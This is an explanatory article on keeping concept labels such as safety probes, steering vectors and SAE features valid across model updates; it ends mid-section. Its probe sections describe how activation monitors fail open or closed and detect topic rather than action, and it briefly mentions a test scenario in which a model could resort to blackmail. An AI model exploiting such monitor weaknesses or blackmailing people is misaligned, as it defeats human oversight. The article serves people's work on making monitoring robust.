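# Keeping human-machine concept vocabularies stable across retraining and model updates

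## What is a human-machine concept vocabulary, and what happens to it when a model is updated?

A human-machine concept vocabulary is a set of labelled concepts that people use to read or steer an AI model. Each label, such as "harmful request" or "flattery", is tied to something measurable inside the model, often a list of a few thousand numbers computed from one saved version of the model (a checkpoint). Developers compress their models, train them further and eventually replace them. The labels keep the same wording through these changes, but the numbers may no longer pick out the same concepts.

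Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a language model and wants to catch harmful requests. Its engineers run 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through the model and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes internally. They label the probe "harmful request". They then score another 1,000 harmless prompts and set the probe's threshold so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. Some months later, the company installs the supplier's new release of the model but leaves the probe and threshold unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026) based their experiments in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* on this situation. The company still believes that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, although it measured that rate on the old model.

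### The tools and how people measure them

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then passes through a stack of numbered layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector of numbers for it, called the activation. The activation's length is the model's width, which is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). So at any layer of that model, the activation for the question mark in "How can I kill a Python process?" is a list of 4,096 numbers. It differs from the activation for the question mark in "How can I kill a person?" because the model has mixed in information from the earlier words.

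A linear probe turns such a list into a single score, s = w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It multiplies each number in x by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds b. Engineers choose w and b so that the question about the person scores high and the one about the Python process scores low. Only movement of x along the direction w changes the score. An update can therefore shift a model's activations far at right angles to w without changing any score, while a modest shift along w changes them all.

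The probe flags any prompt that scores at or above the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful ones. These two rates, measured at the threshold in use, are the probe's operating point. Researchers more often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

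AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is a poor guide to how a frozen probe (one left unchanged after an update) will perform in use. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and an update adds 0.8 to every score. Every harmful prompt that outscored a harmless one still does, so AUROC stays the same. But a harmless prompt that used to score 0.3 now scores 1.1 and is flagged. Shire and Kim say a guardrail fails closed when an update at least doubles its false-positive rate, and fails open when an update cuts that rate to half or less.

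Choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests classifiers set to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead widened the "safety margin" of its cybersecurity classifiers compared with earlier models, accepting more blocked harmless requests in exchange for fewer missed dangerous ones. Updating a model while keeping the threshold fixed can shift this balance by accident, in either direction.

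A probe only reads a model's activations, while a steering vector changes the model's behaviour when engineers add it to the activations, or subtract it, during text generation. Engineers often build steering vectors from two contrasting sets of prompts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, takes the difference between the average activations when the model is being tested and those in ordinary use. The resulting direction can serve as a probe for "this is a test", and adding or subtracting it can push the model towards or away from acting as if it were being tested.

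A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns, without predefined concepts, to rewrite each of a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction and a pattern of when it becomes active, and people label it afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature is active mostly on passages from leases and licence agreements, somebody might label it "legal contracts". That label is a guess from examples, so it could be wrong even before the model is updated. A crosscoder is a variant that learns one shared dictionary for two or more models, so researchers can look for features the models have in common.

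Researchers can also teach the model a new word, or neologism. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a word to the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT by training one new vector to represent it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After training, when a user ended a question by asking for the kind of answer the new word described, the model replied with a single sentence, whereas Gemma's usual answers ran to about 43 sentences. Neologisms and steering vectors are both control handles, meaning labelled ways of changing what a model does.

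### Why ordinary words may not be enough

Most of the labels above are borrowed from everyday language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such borrowing misleads because people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. They hold that some concepts are unique to humans and others to machines, and they expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. Their example of a machine-only concept is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. Their example of a concept that seems shared comes from a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network in 2017. Its activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and the researchers named it the "sentiment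 neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the unit probably departs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has described.

If the premise holds, then understanding and controlling a model is a problem of communication, and people who lack words for each other's concepts usually make new ones. A good new word is precise enough to inform and general enough to reuse. It also combines with other words, so a person can ask for an answer that is "good" in the machine's sense but short. There is some evidence that people can learn machine concepts. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title.

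The experiment with single-sentence answers gave some support for the premise. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word, and it suggested "lack", among others. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, even though English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief". Still, this was an informal finding about one word, and Google built both models, so it is weak evidence about machine concepts in general.

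Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give two arguments against the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself. On that view, language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code within a few years, so the set of shared concepts will keep growing with scale until it includes everything. Their first argument is that models still react drastically to prompt changes that mean nothing to a person, and people cannot reason about why. Their second is that systems that outperform people will widen the gap again, because by definition we do not yet know how to do what we cannot do. The second argument is open to doubt, because a system might outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and with fewer mistakes, which would require no new vocabulary.

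Measurements from 2026 partly support the objection. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models came closer to human ratings of word meaning on most dimensions, though not on emotion or animacy. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports less progress on abstract words. In one of its experiments, the strongest models' answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with human answers, compared with about 0.92 between people, and parameter count made no consistent difference. Many labels that matter for oversight, such as "deceptive" or "harmful", are abstract, so scale alone seems unlikely to close this gap for them soon.

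Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim teach a word to one frozen model. They count the freezing as a merit because a user who leaves the word out gets exactly the original model's output. They leave open whether the word would still work in the model's next version. The learned vector has its effect only through the model's weights, and an update changes those weights. The next version may still hold a similar concept, since *The Grounding Gap* finds that models' answers correlate much more strongly with each other than with people's. Even then, the old vector might not pick out that concept in the new model.

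### What each kind of update leaves fixed

Every tool described so far depends on the model's shape. A probe, a steering vector or an SAE is built for a particular layer and width, and a taught word needs a slot in the token vocabulary and a vector of the right length. The table lists updates by how much they can change the model, from least to most.

| Update | What the developer does | What stays fixed |
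|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16 | Weights, apart from rounding; layer numbering, width and tokenizer |
| Adapter fine-tuning | Trains small extra matrices alongside the existing weights, and may later merge them in | Original weights until a merge; layer numbering, width and tokenizer |
| Full fine-tuning | Continues training on new examples, with every weight free to move | Layer numbering and width; normally the tokenizer |
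| Reinforcement learning | Continues training by rewarding good outputs | Layer numbering and width; normally the tokenizer; often many of the weights |
| Distillation | Trains a student model on text from a stronger one | The student's own layer numbering, width and usually tokenizer; nothing in common with the teacher is certain |
| Replacement | Switches to a separately trained model | Nothing for certain |

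The distillation row depends on which model the tool was fitted to. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing base models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1. A probe fitted to the Llama base therefore still has the right shape for the distilled student, but a probe fitted to R1 may not.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest exception to the order because it changes a model less than it could. Tsatsos cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that it updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. In Tsatsos's own preliminary run, activations in the reinforcement-learning checkpoints had a cosine of 0.9998 or higher with the base model's (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A longer or harsher course of reinforcement learning could move a model further.

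Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Shire and Kim considered the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 but had to leave it out because the width changed. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 enlarged its predecessor's token vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 entries. Llama 3.1 kept the width, layers and vocabulary of Llama 3 but changed how the model encodes token positions, and raised the longest input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Its chat version also puts a default block of system text before the user's message, so the same question now reaches the model as a different input.

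If an update changes the model's width, the old probe stops working with an error, because a probe with 3,584 weights cannot multiply a vector of 4,096 numbers. If the width stays the same, the probe still runs and produces a plausible score for every prompt, but users cannot tell from the score whether it still tracks harm. In principle, the same uncertainty applies even after quantization, since engineers train a probe "once per model, task and precision", according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

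### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes Google has deployed to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The study concerns requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the model already computes, and the best probes came close to the accuracy of a full language model acting as the judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. When choosing thresholds, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A frozen threshold that fails closed after an update would therefore produce more false alarms, the error they most wanted to avoid.

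Kramár and colleagues examine in detail how probes fail when the input changes. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks buried in very long ones. They also test multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They do not discuss retraining probes for new versions of Gemini, so it is unclear from their paper whether Google refits its probes at each release. Google could do so fairly easily, since it controls the weights and the main training set held only 3,175 examples. Shire and Kim assume that a model is replaced while its probe stays frozen, and they make no claim about any deployed system. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), however, describes monitors that stay frozen while developers quantize and fine-tune the models beneath them. The risk is probably greatest for outside auditors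 and for companies that build on other people's models, who may have neither the labelled data nor the warning that a developer has.

Providers routinely replace models. Google Cloud, for example, typically sets a retirement date for each stable Gemini version, after which Google permanently deactivates it. Google advises customers to run regression tests when the model changes, to check that the new version's outputs are at least as good as the old one's. Because these tests compare outputs, a new version could pass them all while a probe fitted to the old version's activations flagged ten times as many harmless prompts as before.

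## When has a concept label changed its meaning?

False alarms can jump after an update even when a label has kept its meaning. Moving the threshold fixes the problem if the update only raised every score, but not if the probe now responds to a different kind of prompt. To choose the right repair, engineers have to find out which of five things has changed: the coordinates in which the model represents the concept, the scale and offset of the scores, the inputs that activate the probe or feature, its causal effect on the model's behaviour, or the definition people have in mind when they use the label.

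| What may have changed | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | Fit a new probe to the updated model, using the original labelled prompts. The concept has moved if the new probe regains the old accuracy and the frozen one does not. |
| Scale and offset | Score the original prompts with the frozen probe. AUROC stays the same, but the error rates at the old threshold change. |
| Activating inputs | Ask people who don't know the label to describe the inputs that now score highest. Also score near misses, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" |
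| Causal effect | Add the direction to the activations at several strengths, and compare the results with those of random and unrelated directions of equal size. |
| Human definition | Ask people to label the same prompts under the old and the current definition, and count the disagreements. |

The human definition of a concept can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the company decides that questions about the lethal dose of a medicine, which it used to allow, now count as harmful. The model's activations and the probe's scores stay the same, but a probe that does not flag these questions is now wrong about them. No measurement inside the model could detect this change. Refitting the probe on the original 4,000 prompts would reproduce the old definition unless someone relabelled them first.

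The concept that activates a feature can also differ from the concept the feature produces in the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites a finding by Arad and colleagues that SAE features that respond clearly to a concept rarely produce it clearly in the output. Auditors therefore need to check both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output.

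### A worked example

Suppose the company's "harmful request" probe gives harmless prompts scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful prompts scores that follow the same curve with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

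Now an update turns every score s into 1.2s + 0.5. A harmless prompt sets off the alarm if its old score was at least 1.525, because 1.2 × 1.525 + 0.5 = 2.33. About 6.4% of harmless prompts scored that high, so the 1,000 prompts the engineers used to set the threshold would produce about 64 alarms instead of 10. By Shire and Kim's definition, the guardrail has failed closed. It also catches 93% of harmful prompts, up from 75%. The probe still picks out the same concept, since AUROC is still 0.983 and moving the threshold to 1.2 × 2.33 + 0.5 = 3.296 restores both old rates exactly.

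Suppose instead that the concept's direction turns by 60 degrees, while harmless prompts stay centred on zero and activations vary equally in every direction. The frozen probe measures only the part of the difference along its old direction, which is 3 × cos 60° = 1.5. Its AUROC falls to Φ(1.5/√2), or about 0.86, while refitting the probe along the new direction restores it to 0.983. The frozen probe still flags 1% of harmless prompts but catches only 20% of harmful ones, so a company that monitored only the false-positive rate would miss the failure.

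The refitted probe's score of 0.983 is good evidence that the model still separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones, but it doesn't prove that the concept is the same. For example, a third group of prompts, rude but harmless, might have averaged 3 before the update along a rudeness direction at right angles to harm. The original probe would have flagged only 1% of them. If the update turned the harm direction 60 degrees towards rudeness, the two directions would be only 30 degrees apart. Rude prompts would then average 3 × cos 30° = 2.6 on the refitted probe, which would flag 61% of them at the old threshold. Even a probe fitted to tell harmful prompts from rude ones would reach an AUROC of only 0.86, compared with 0.999 before the update. The engineers would miss this change if their test set contained no rude prompts.

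An SAE feature's label can become wrong after a model update, and neither recalibrating nor refitting will correct it. The SAE approximates each activation x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. Engineers judge the SAE by how close this sum comes to x, which doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose the feature labelled "harmful request" was active on 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 1 of 100 medical questions before an update, and is active on 5 of the harmful prompts and 90 of the medical questions after it. The sum may be as close to x as before, because other features now carry the information about harm, but the label is wrong and needs to be replaced.

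### Can two networks share a concept at all?

The rude prompts raise the question of what would make a concept in one network the same as a concept in another. Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1990s, with brains and very small neural networks in mind. Paul Churchland held that an activation's meaning depends on where it lies in the space of possible activations, so that neighbouring activations have similar meanings. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who called this view state-space semantics, objected that "neighbouring" makes sense only within a single space. Two people's brains have different numbers of neurons, wired differently, so a position in one brain's space is not a position in the other's. Churchland could say that two spaces are the same if their dimensions have the same meanings, but sameness of meaning was what his theory set out to explain.

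The objection applies directly to model updates. If the new version has a different width, its activations have a different number of dimensions. Even at the same width, the 500th number in the new activation may not have the same role as the 500th number in the old one.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compare two networks without matching their dimensions. They run the same m inputs through both networks and measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the lists is their measure of similarity. Rotating, reflecting or shifting all of a network's activations together doesn't change the distances. Scaling them all by the same factor changes the distances but not the correlation. The networks can also have different widths, since each distance is a single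 number regardless of the number of dimensions.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Networks with 3 to 10 units in the middle layer arranged the colours in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.93. The input format made more difference. Some networks received measurements of the light that each sample reflected, while others received only the digits of the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. In the experiment that varied the number of units, the correlation between these two groups was about 0.3, although both had learned to name the same five colours. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low correlation mainly to shorter training, since an earlier experiment had given a higher figure.

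The two researchers published a fuller version of this work in 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Churchland used the work to answer the objection about differing architectures. The entry treats that objection as answered, but describes severe obstacles to building a traditional theory of meaning on similarity. Anchor-based coordinates, a later practical application of the idea, describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples.

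Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that Churchland had confused a neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with a semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hard or heavy. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but only one of them might think that rocks are alive. Their concepts match on every dimension they share, but it seems wrong to call the concepts similar. In the same way, a method might match brain states across different brains perfectly without matching what those states are about.

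The three positions lead to different conclusions about a retrained model. Churchland would say that the model has kept a concept, to some degree, if the concept has kept its place among the model's other concepts. Laakso and Cottrell make this measurable. For them, the old and new versions represent a set of prompts in the same way if the distances between the prompts have the same pattern in both. Fodor and Lepore offer no criterion and think that nobody has one, but they hold that two expressions with the same meaning must apply to exactly the same things. By that standard, a label that comes to cover even a few new prompts has changed its meaning, however similar the activations are.

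The worked example supports Laakso and Cottrell's view about coordinates. If an update rotates all the activations together by 60 degrees, the frozen probe fails, but the distances between them stay the same and a refitted probe works as well as before, so it would be odd to say that the model had lost its concept of harm. If only the harm direction turns towards rudeness, the distance between the average harmful prompt and the average rude one shrinks from 4.2 to 1.6, and a comparison that included both kinds of prompt could detect the change.

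Fodor and Lepore are more convincing when they point out that things are always similar in some particular respect, and that the respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very much like one without. A correlation over all pairs of prompts can hide such differences because it averages over them. Suppose an update changes how a model represents 10 of 1,000 prompts, and that those 10 are all about biological weapons. The change affects 9,945 of the 499,500 distances between prompts, or about 2%. The correlation could stay close to 1 even if a monitor missed all 10 prompts.

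In another of their examples, a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee is built into a larger brain, with the connections among those neurons intact. The same activity may no longer cause flight, because its effect depends on the rest of the brain. Something similar can happen when fine-tuning changes only the later layers of a language model. The activations at an earlier layer stay identical and the correlation there is exactly 1, but a steering vector added at that layer as a control handle may have a new effect. Neuroscientists also compare distances, a method they call representational similarity analysis, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism.

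Fodor and Lepore's argument about beliefs is harder to apply. If one person knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara, then on Churchland's view their concepts of Nebraska lie in spaces with different dimensions, and Fodor and Lepore say that similarity between the two is undefined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Calvo Garzón added that two people's concepts of "grandmother" would have very low measured similarity because they know such different things about their grandmothers. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning. But a standard that treated any change in knowledge as a change in meaning would be useless for judging updates, because nearly all fine-tuning teaches a model something and so no label would survive.

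Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, propose that two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their two systems, even if they aren't identical. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but they don't correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile is a better match. They wrote a program that looks for such matches using only the distances between concepts within each system, and tested it on random points and slightly displaced copies of them. At one level of displacement, the program matched every point correctly less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five, and 92% with fifteen. More concepts made the task easier because each one helped to fix the positions of the others.

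Goldstone and Rogosky accept that matching concepts does not settle what they are about, and their simulations worked better when they added outside information. Engineers who compare two versions of a model have plenty of this information, because they know which prompt produced each activation and can ask people whether that prompt is harmful. They therefore don't need a general theory of meaning. They can use distances to check the coordinates, labelled prompts to check what the probe detects, and steering to check its effects.

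### Labels that were wrong before the update

Comparing an updated model with its predecessor shows only whether a label's meaning has stayed the same, so a label that was wrong from the start can pass every comparison. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, give reason to think that this happens with labels that matter for safety. They examined three ways of using a model's activations to predict a harmful action before the model takes it, and none held up.

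One test trained probes to predict what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would do after being given the opening of an unsafe answer, using the activation at the last token of that opening. The topic of the prompt could be predicted from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one topic and testing on another brought no benefit in five of six combinations. Someone could easily label a probe like this "about to act harmfully" when it mostly detects topics on which the model often does so.

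Suppose the developer then updates the model so that it refuses far more often on those same topics. A probe that detects topics would give the same scores as before, so it would pass the test for scale and offset. But it would be much worse at predicting the model's behaviour, because that behaviour has changed. To catch this, an evaluator has to keep the topic fixed and compare cases where the model goes on to act harmfully with cases where it doesn't.

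Fomin and colleagues found a starker mismatch in a direction that separates a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from its base version with an AUROC of 1.000. But the direction never crossed its alarm threshold, either in the 143 contexts they checked just before the model's turn or in the 342 cases where the model carried on with an unsafe answer.

Their last test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The emotion scores made sense as descriptions of the text. However, when two versions of the scenario began with the same words, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first difference. This is expected because the model processes text from left to right, and it means that scores from before that point could not have predicted which way the story would go. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less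 specific once the researchers compared it with steering towards cats, weather, sports and geography. The test for causal effect needs unrelated directions like these because steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes its behavior.

Other probes may do better than the ones in these three cases. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behaviour into 18 narrower indicators and uses linear probes to look for each one. Narrow labels are easier to define clearly and therefore easier to check, although a probe for a narrow label might still pick up the topic.

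Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a related problem with SAE labels. Researchers usually confirm a feature's name by steering with it at one typical strength, but they tried a range of positive and negative strengths. One feature in Gemma-2-2B-it had a label about AI disclaimers, such as "I don't have personal feelings", and comparisons with humans. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer, and 6% spoke as a collective "we". When the researchers subtracted the feature at moderate strength, the answers remained fluent, but the share with disclaimers fell to 61% and the share using the collective voice rose to 100%.

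So the label described the texts on which the feature is normally active, which the two researchers call its activation regime, but not everything the feature does when somebody strengthens or weakens it. If an auditor had tested the feature at one strength before an update and another afterwards, the change from disclaimers to "we" might have looked like a change of meaning. Both tests have to use the same range of strengths, scaled to the typical size of the activations in each version.

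There is little evidence that such switches are common. In Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, steering a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" also replaced disclaimers, this time with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 steered answers were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the steered answers. The researchers also screened the 47 of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features that they had not examined closely and found no further switches. They attribute this to the poor quality of the steered text, so the result doesn't show that switches are rare.

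Testing features one at a time can also miss what they do together. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three Qwen features at moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, it sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers to their test prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions that distorted the activations equally. A test that steers with each feature separately might therefore miss an update that changed how these features work together.

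Part of the mismatch between label and effect may also come from a model update, rather than from labelling errors alone. The SAEs for Gemma and Qwen were trained on the base models, but the researchers applied them to the later chat versions. The labels came from the chat models' own answers, while the directions dated from before the chat training. Only Llama's SAE was trained on a chat model, and the switch from one voice to another was shown only in Gemma and Qwen.

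## What can the study of changing word meanings in human languages teach?

Words in human languages can also change meaning while keeping their spelling, and linguists have studied how this happens since at least 1839. Over the past two decades, they have begun to measure these changes by comparing vectors, much as engineers do with two versions of a model. Control experiments showed that some of the early results were largely noise, and these experiments are probably the most useful thing an auditor can take from the field.

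### Kinds of change

The table pairs five kinds of change with hypothetical counterparts in a concept vocabulary. All the historical words except "plane" are examples that Dubossarsky (2018) uses to introduce the subject in *Semantic change at large*. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) trace the newer sense of "plane" through the adjectives around it: "military" became more common in the 20th century, while "horizontal" and "vertical" became rarer.

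| Kind of change | Historical word | Possible counterpart after a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Broadening | "Bird" meant a young bird and now means any bird | A "harmful request" probe also flags rude but harmless prompts |
| Narrowing | "Girl" meant a child of either sex and now means a young female | The same probe flags requests about weapons but no longer those about fraud |
| Gain of a sense | "Plane" came to mean an aircraft as well as a flat surface | A "legal contracts" feature also becomes active on recipes |
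| Loss of a sense | "Broadcast" has largely lost the sense of scattering seed | A feature active on both snakes and Python code stops responding to snakes |
| Change of evaluation | "Awful" meant inspiring wonder and now means terribly bad | A "flattery" feature is active on the same texts, but strengthening it now raises the model's rating of an answer instead of lowering it |

Broadening and new senses cause false alarms, while narrowing and lost senses cause misses. A change of evaluation may cause neither, because the feature is still active on the same texts. Engineers would have to steer with the feature to notice the change.

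The human definition behind a label can broaden too. Psychologists have argued since 2016 that words for harm, such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma", have come to cover milder cases.

### Comparing word vectors from two periods

Computational methods for detecting changes in meaning are based on the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Researchers split a collection of texts into periods and train a set of word vectors on each, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. They then align the sets from two periods and calculate how far each word's vector has moved. The usual measure is cosine distance, 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|), where a and b are the word's old and new vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

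The alignment is necessary because training determines only the relative positions of the vectors. As with a network's activations, rotating the whole set changes no distance or angle within it, and the rotation a training run produces depends largely on chance. The angle between "bird" and "nest" can therefore be compared across the two sets, but the individual numbers in their vectors cannot.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, removed the arbitrary rotation with orthogonal Procrustes. Let A be a table with one old word vector per row, and let B hold the new vectors for the same words in the same order. The method finds the matrix R that minimises ‖AR − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The condition on R allows it to rotate or reflect the vectors but not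 to stretch them.

Because R cannot change any vector's length, minimising this difference is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between each rotated old vector and its new counterpart. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, which splits AᵀB into a rotation, a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The best R is UVᵀ, which keeps the rotations and drops the stretch.

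A two-dimensional example shows what alignment does. Suppose "seed" points at 0 degrees in the old texts, "broadcast" at 20 and "radio" at 90. In the new texts, "seed" points at 90 degrees, "broadcast" at 160 and "radio" at 180. Without alignment, "seed" and "radio" each have a cosine distance of 1 from their old positions, although the angle between them is the same as before. Rotating the old vectors by 90 degrees makes these two words match exactly. "Broadcast" is still 50 degrees from its rotated old position, a cosine distance of 0.36, because it has moved from near "seed" to near "radio".

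If these three words were the whole vocabulary, however, Procrustes would rotate by 106 degrees instead of 90, because it gives every word equal weight. That rotation would make "seed" and "radio" appear to have moved slightly (a distance of 0.04) and cut the distance for "broadcast" to 0.17. With 10,000 mostly stable words, one changed word would hardly affect the rotation. But a model update could move a large share of concepts at once, and engineers who use Procrustes to carry probes from one model to another would then face the same problem.

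Comparing nearest neighbours avoids the problem, since a list of words needs no rotation. Hamilton and colleagues found that the closest words to "wanting" in the 1900s included "lacking" and "deficient", while in the 1990s they included "wanted" and "wishing". The lists also show what kind of change took place, which a single distance does not. However, the neighbours can change meaning too, and a short list can change by chance.

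Newer methods use contextual embeddings, which give each occurrence of a word its own vector. Researchers run one language model over sentences from both periods, so all the vectors share the same coordinates and need no alignment. They can compare the average vector for each period, or average the distances between all pairs of old and new uses. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, instead match each use with the closest use from the other period. Suppose "cell" meant a small room or a biological cell, and later also came to mean a phone. Every old use has a close match among the new ones, but the phone uses have no close match among the old ones. The distance is therefore small from old uses to new and large from new uses to old, which suggests that the word has gained a sense.

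A model update reverses this arrangement, because the texts can stay the same while the model changes, so engineers can't assume that the two versions share coordinates. They have to align the versions or compare relative positions, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their colour networks.

### Two laws of change and a control experiment

Hamilton and colleagues trained word vectors for each decade on six collections of texts in English, French, German and Chinese, most of them from Google Books. They tested three kinds of vectors on 28 known shifts in meaning, and all three nearly always got the direction of movement right. Finding new shifts was harder. Each method produced a list of the ten English words that moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the words to be genuine changes on the list from word2vec, the best method, and only one on the list from the worst.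 "Romance" made the word2vec list because some fiction books had advertisements on their covers. "Male" made another list because discussions of gender equality had put it in new contexts without changing its meaning.

The three researchers then proposed two laws, which they expressed as rate of change ∝ f^β × d^γ, where f is a word's frequency and d measures how varied its contexts are, as a stand-in for its number of senses. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly, and β ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across the datasets. One explanation they suggested is that people are more likely to misuse rare words in new ways. Under the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster once frequency is taken into account, and γ ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

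In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested whether the same laws would appear in texts where no word's meaning could have changed. They took 10 million five-word sequences from English fiction for each year of the 20th century and shuffled them across the decades. Every shuffled decade then contained the same mixture of old and new usage, so there was no real change to find. The full results are also in Dubossarsky's thesis.

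The change scores were lower in the shuffled texts but clearly above zero. Their correlation with word frequency was −0.747, nearly the same as the −0.748 in the real texts. Frequency accounted for 67% of the variance in scores in the real texts and 56% in the shuffled ones. Adding the measure of word senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%. In another control comparing random samples from 1999 alone, the correlation with frequency was −0.793.

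The researchers also explained why this happens. Suppose x and y are vectors for the same word from two independent samples of text, scaled to length 1, and both have mean μ. The expected value of x · y is |μ|², so the expected cosine distance is 1 − |μ|². This equals the total variance of each vector, since its squared length is 1. Two noisy estimates of an unchanged meaning will therefore nearly always be some distance apart. Rare words tend to have noisier vectors because there are fewer examples of them, so they appear to have changed more.

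The experiment does not refute the laws outright, and Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably plays a real but small role. Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated some of this problem, so they estimated their laws with word2vec, whereas the main controls used compressed tables of word counts. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results with word2vec in the 1999 samples, but they leave open whether that method has an inherent bias. The controls also greatly weakened a third law, which Dubossarsky had helped propose in 2015 and which held that the most typical members of a category change least.

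### What a no-change control looks like for a model

The same kind of noise can affect probes. Suppose the company from the earlier example splits its 4,000 training prompts into random halves and fits a probe to each half on the same model. Each probe's direction is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. As before, the true averages are 3 apart, and activations vary equally in every direction with standard deviation 1.

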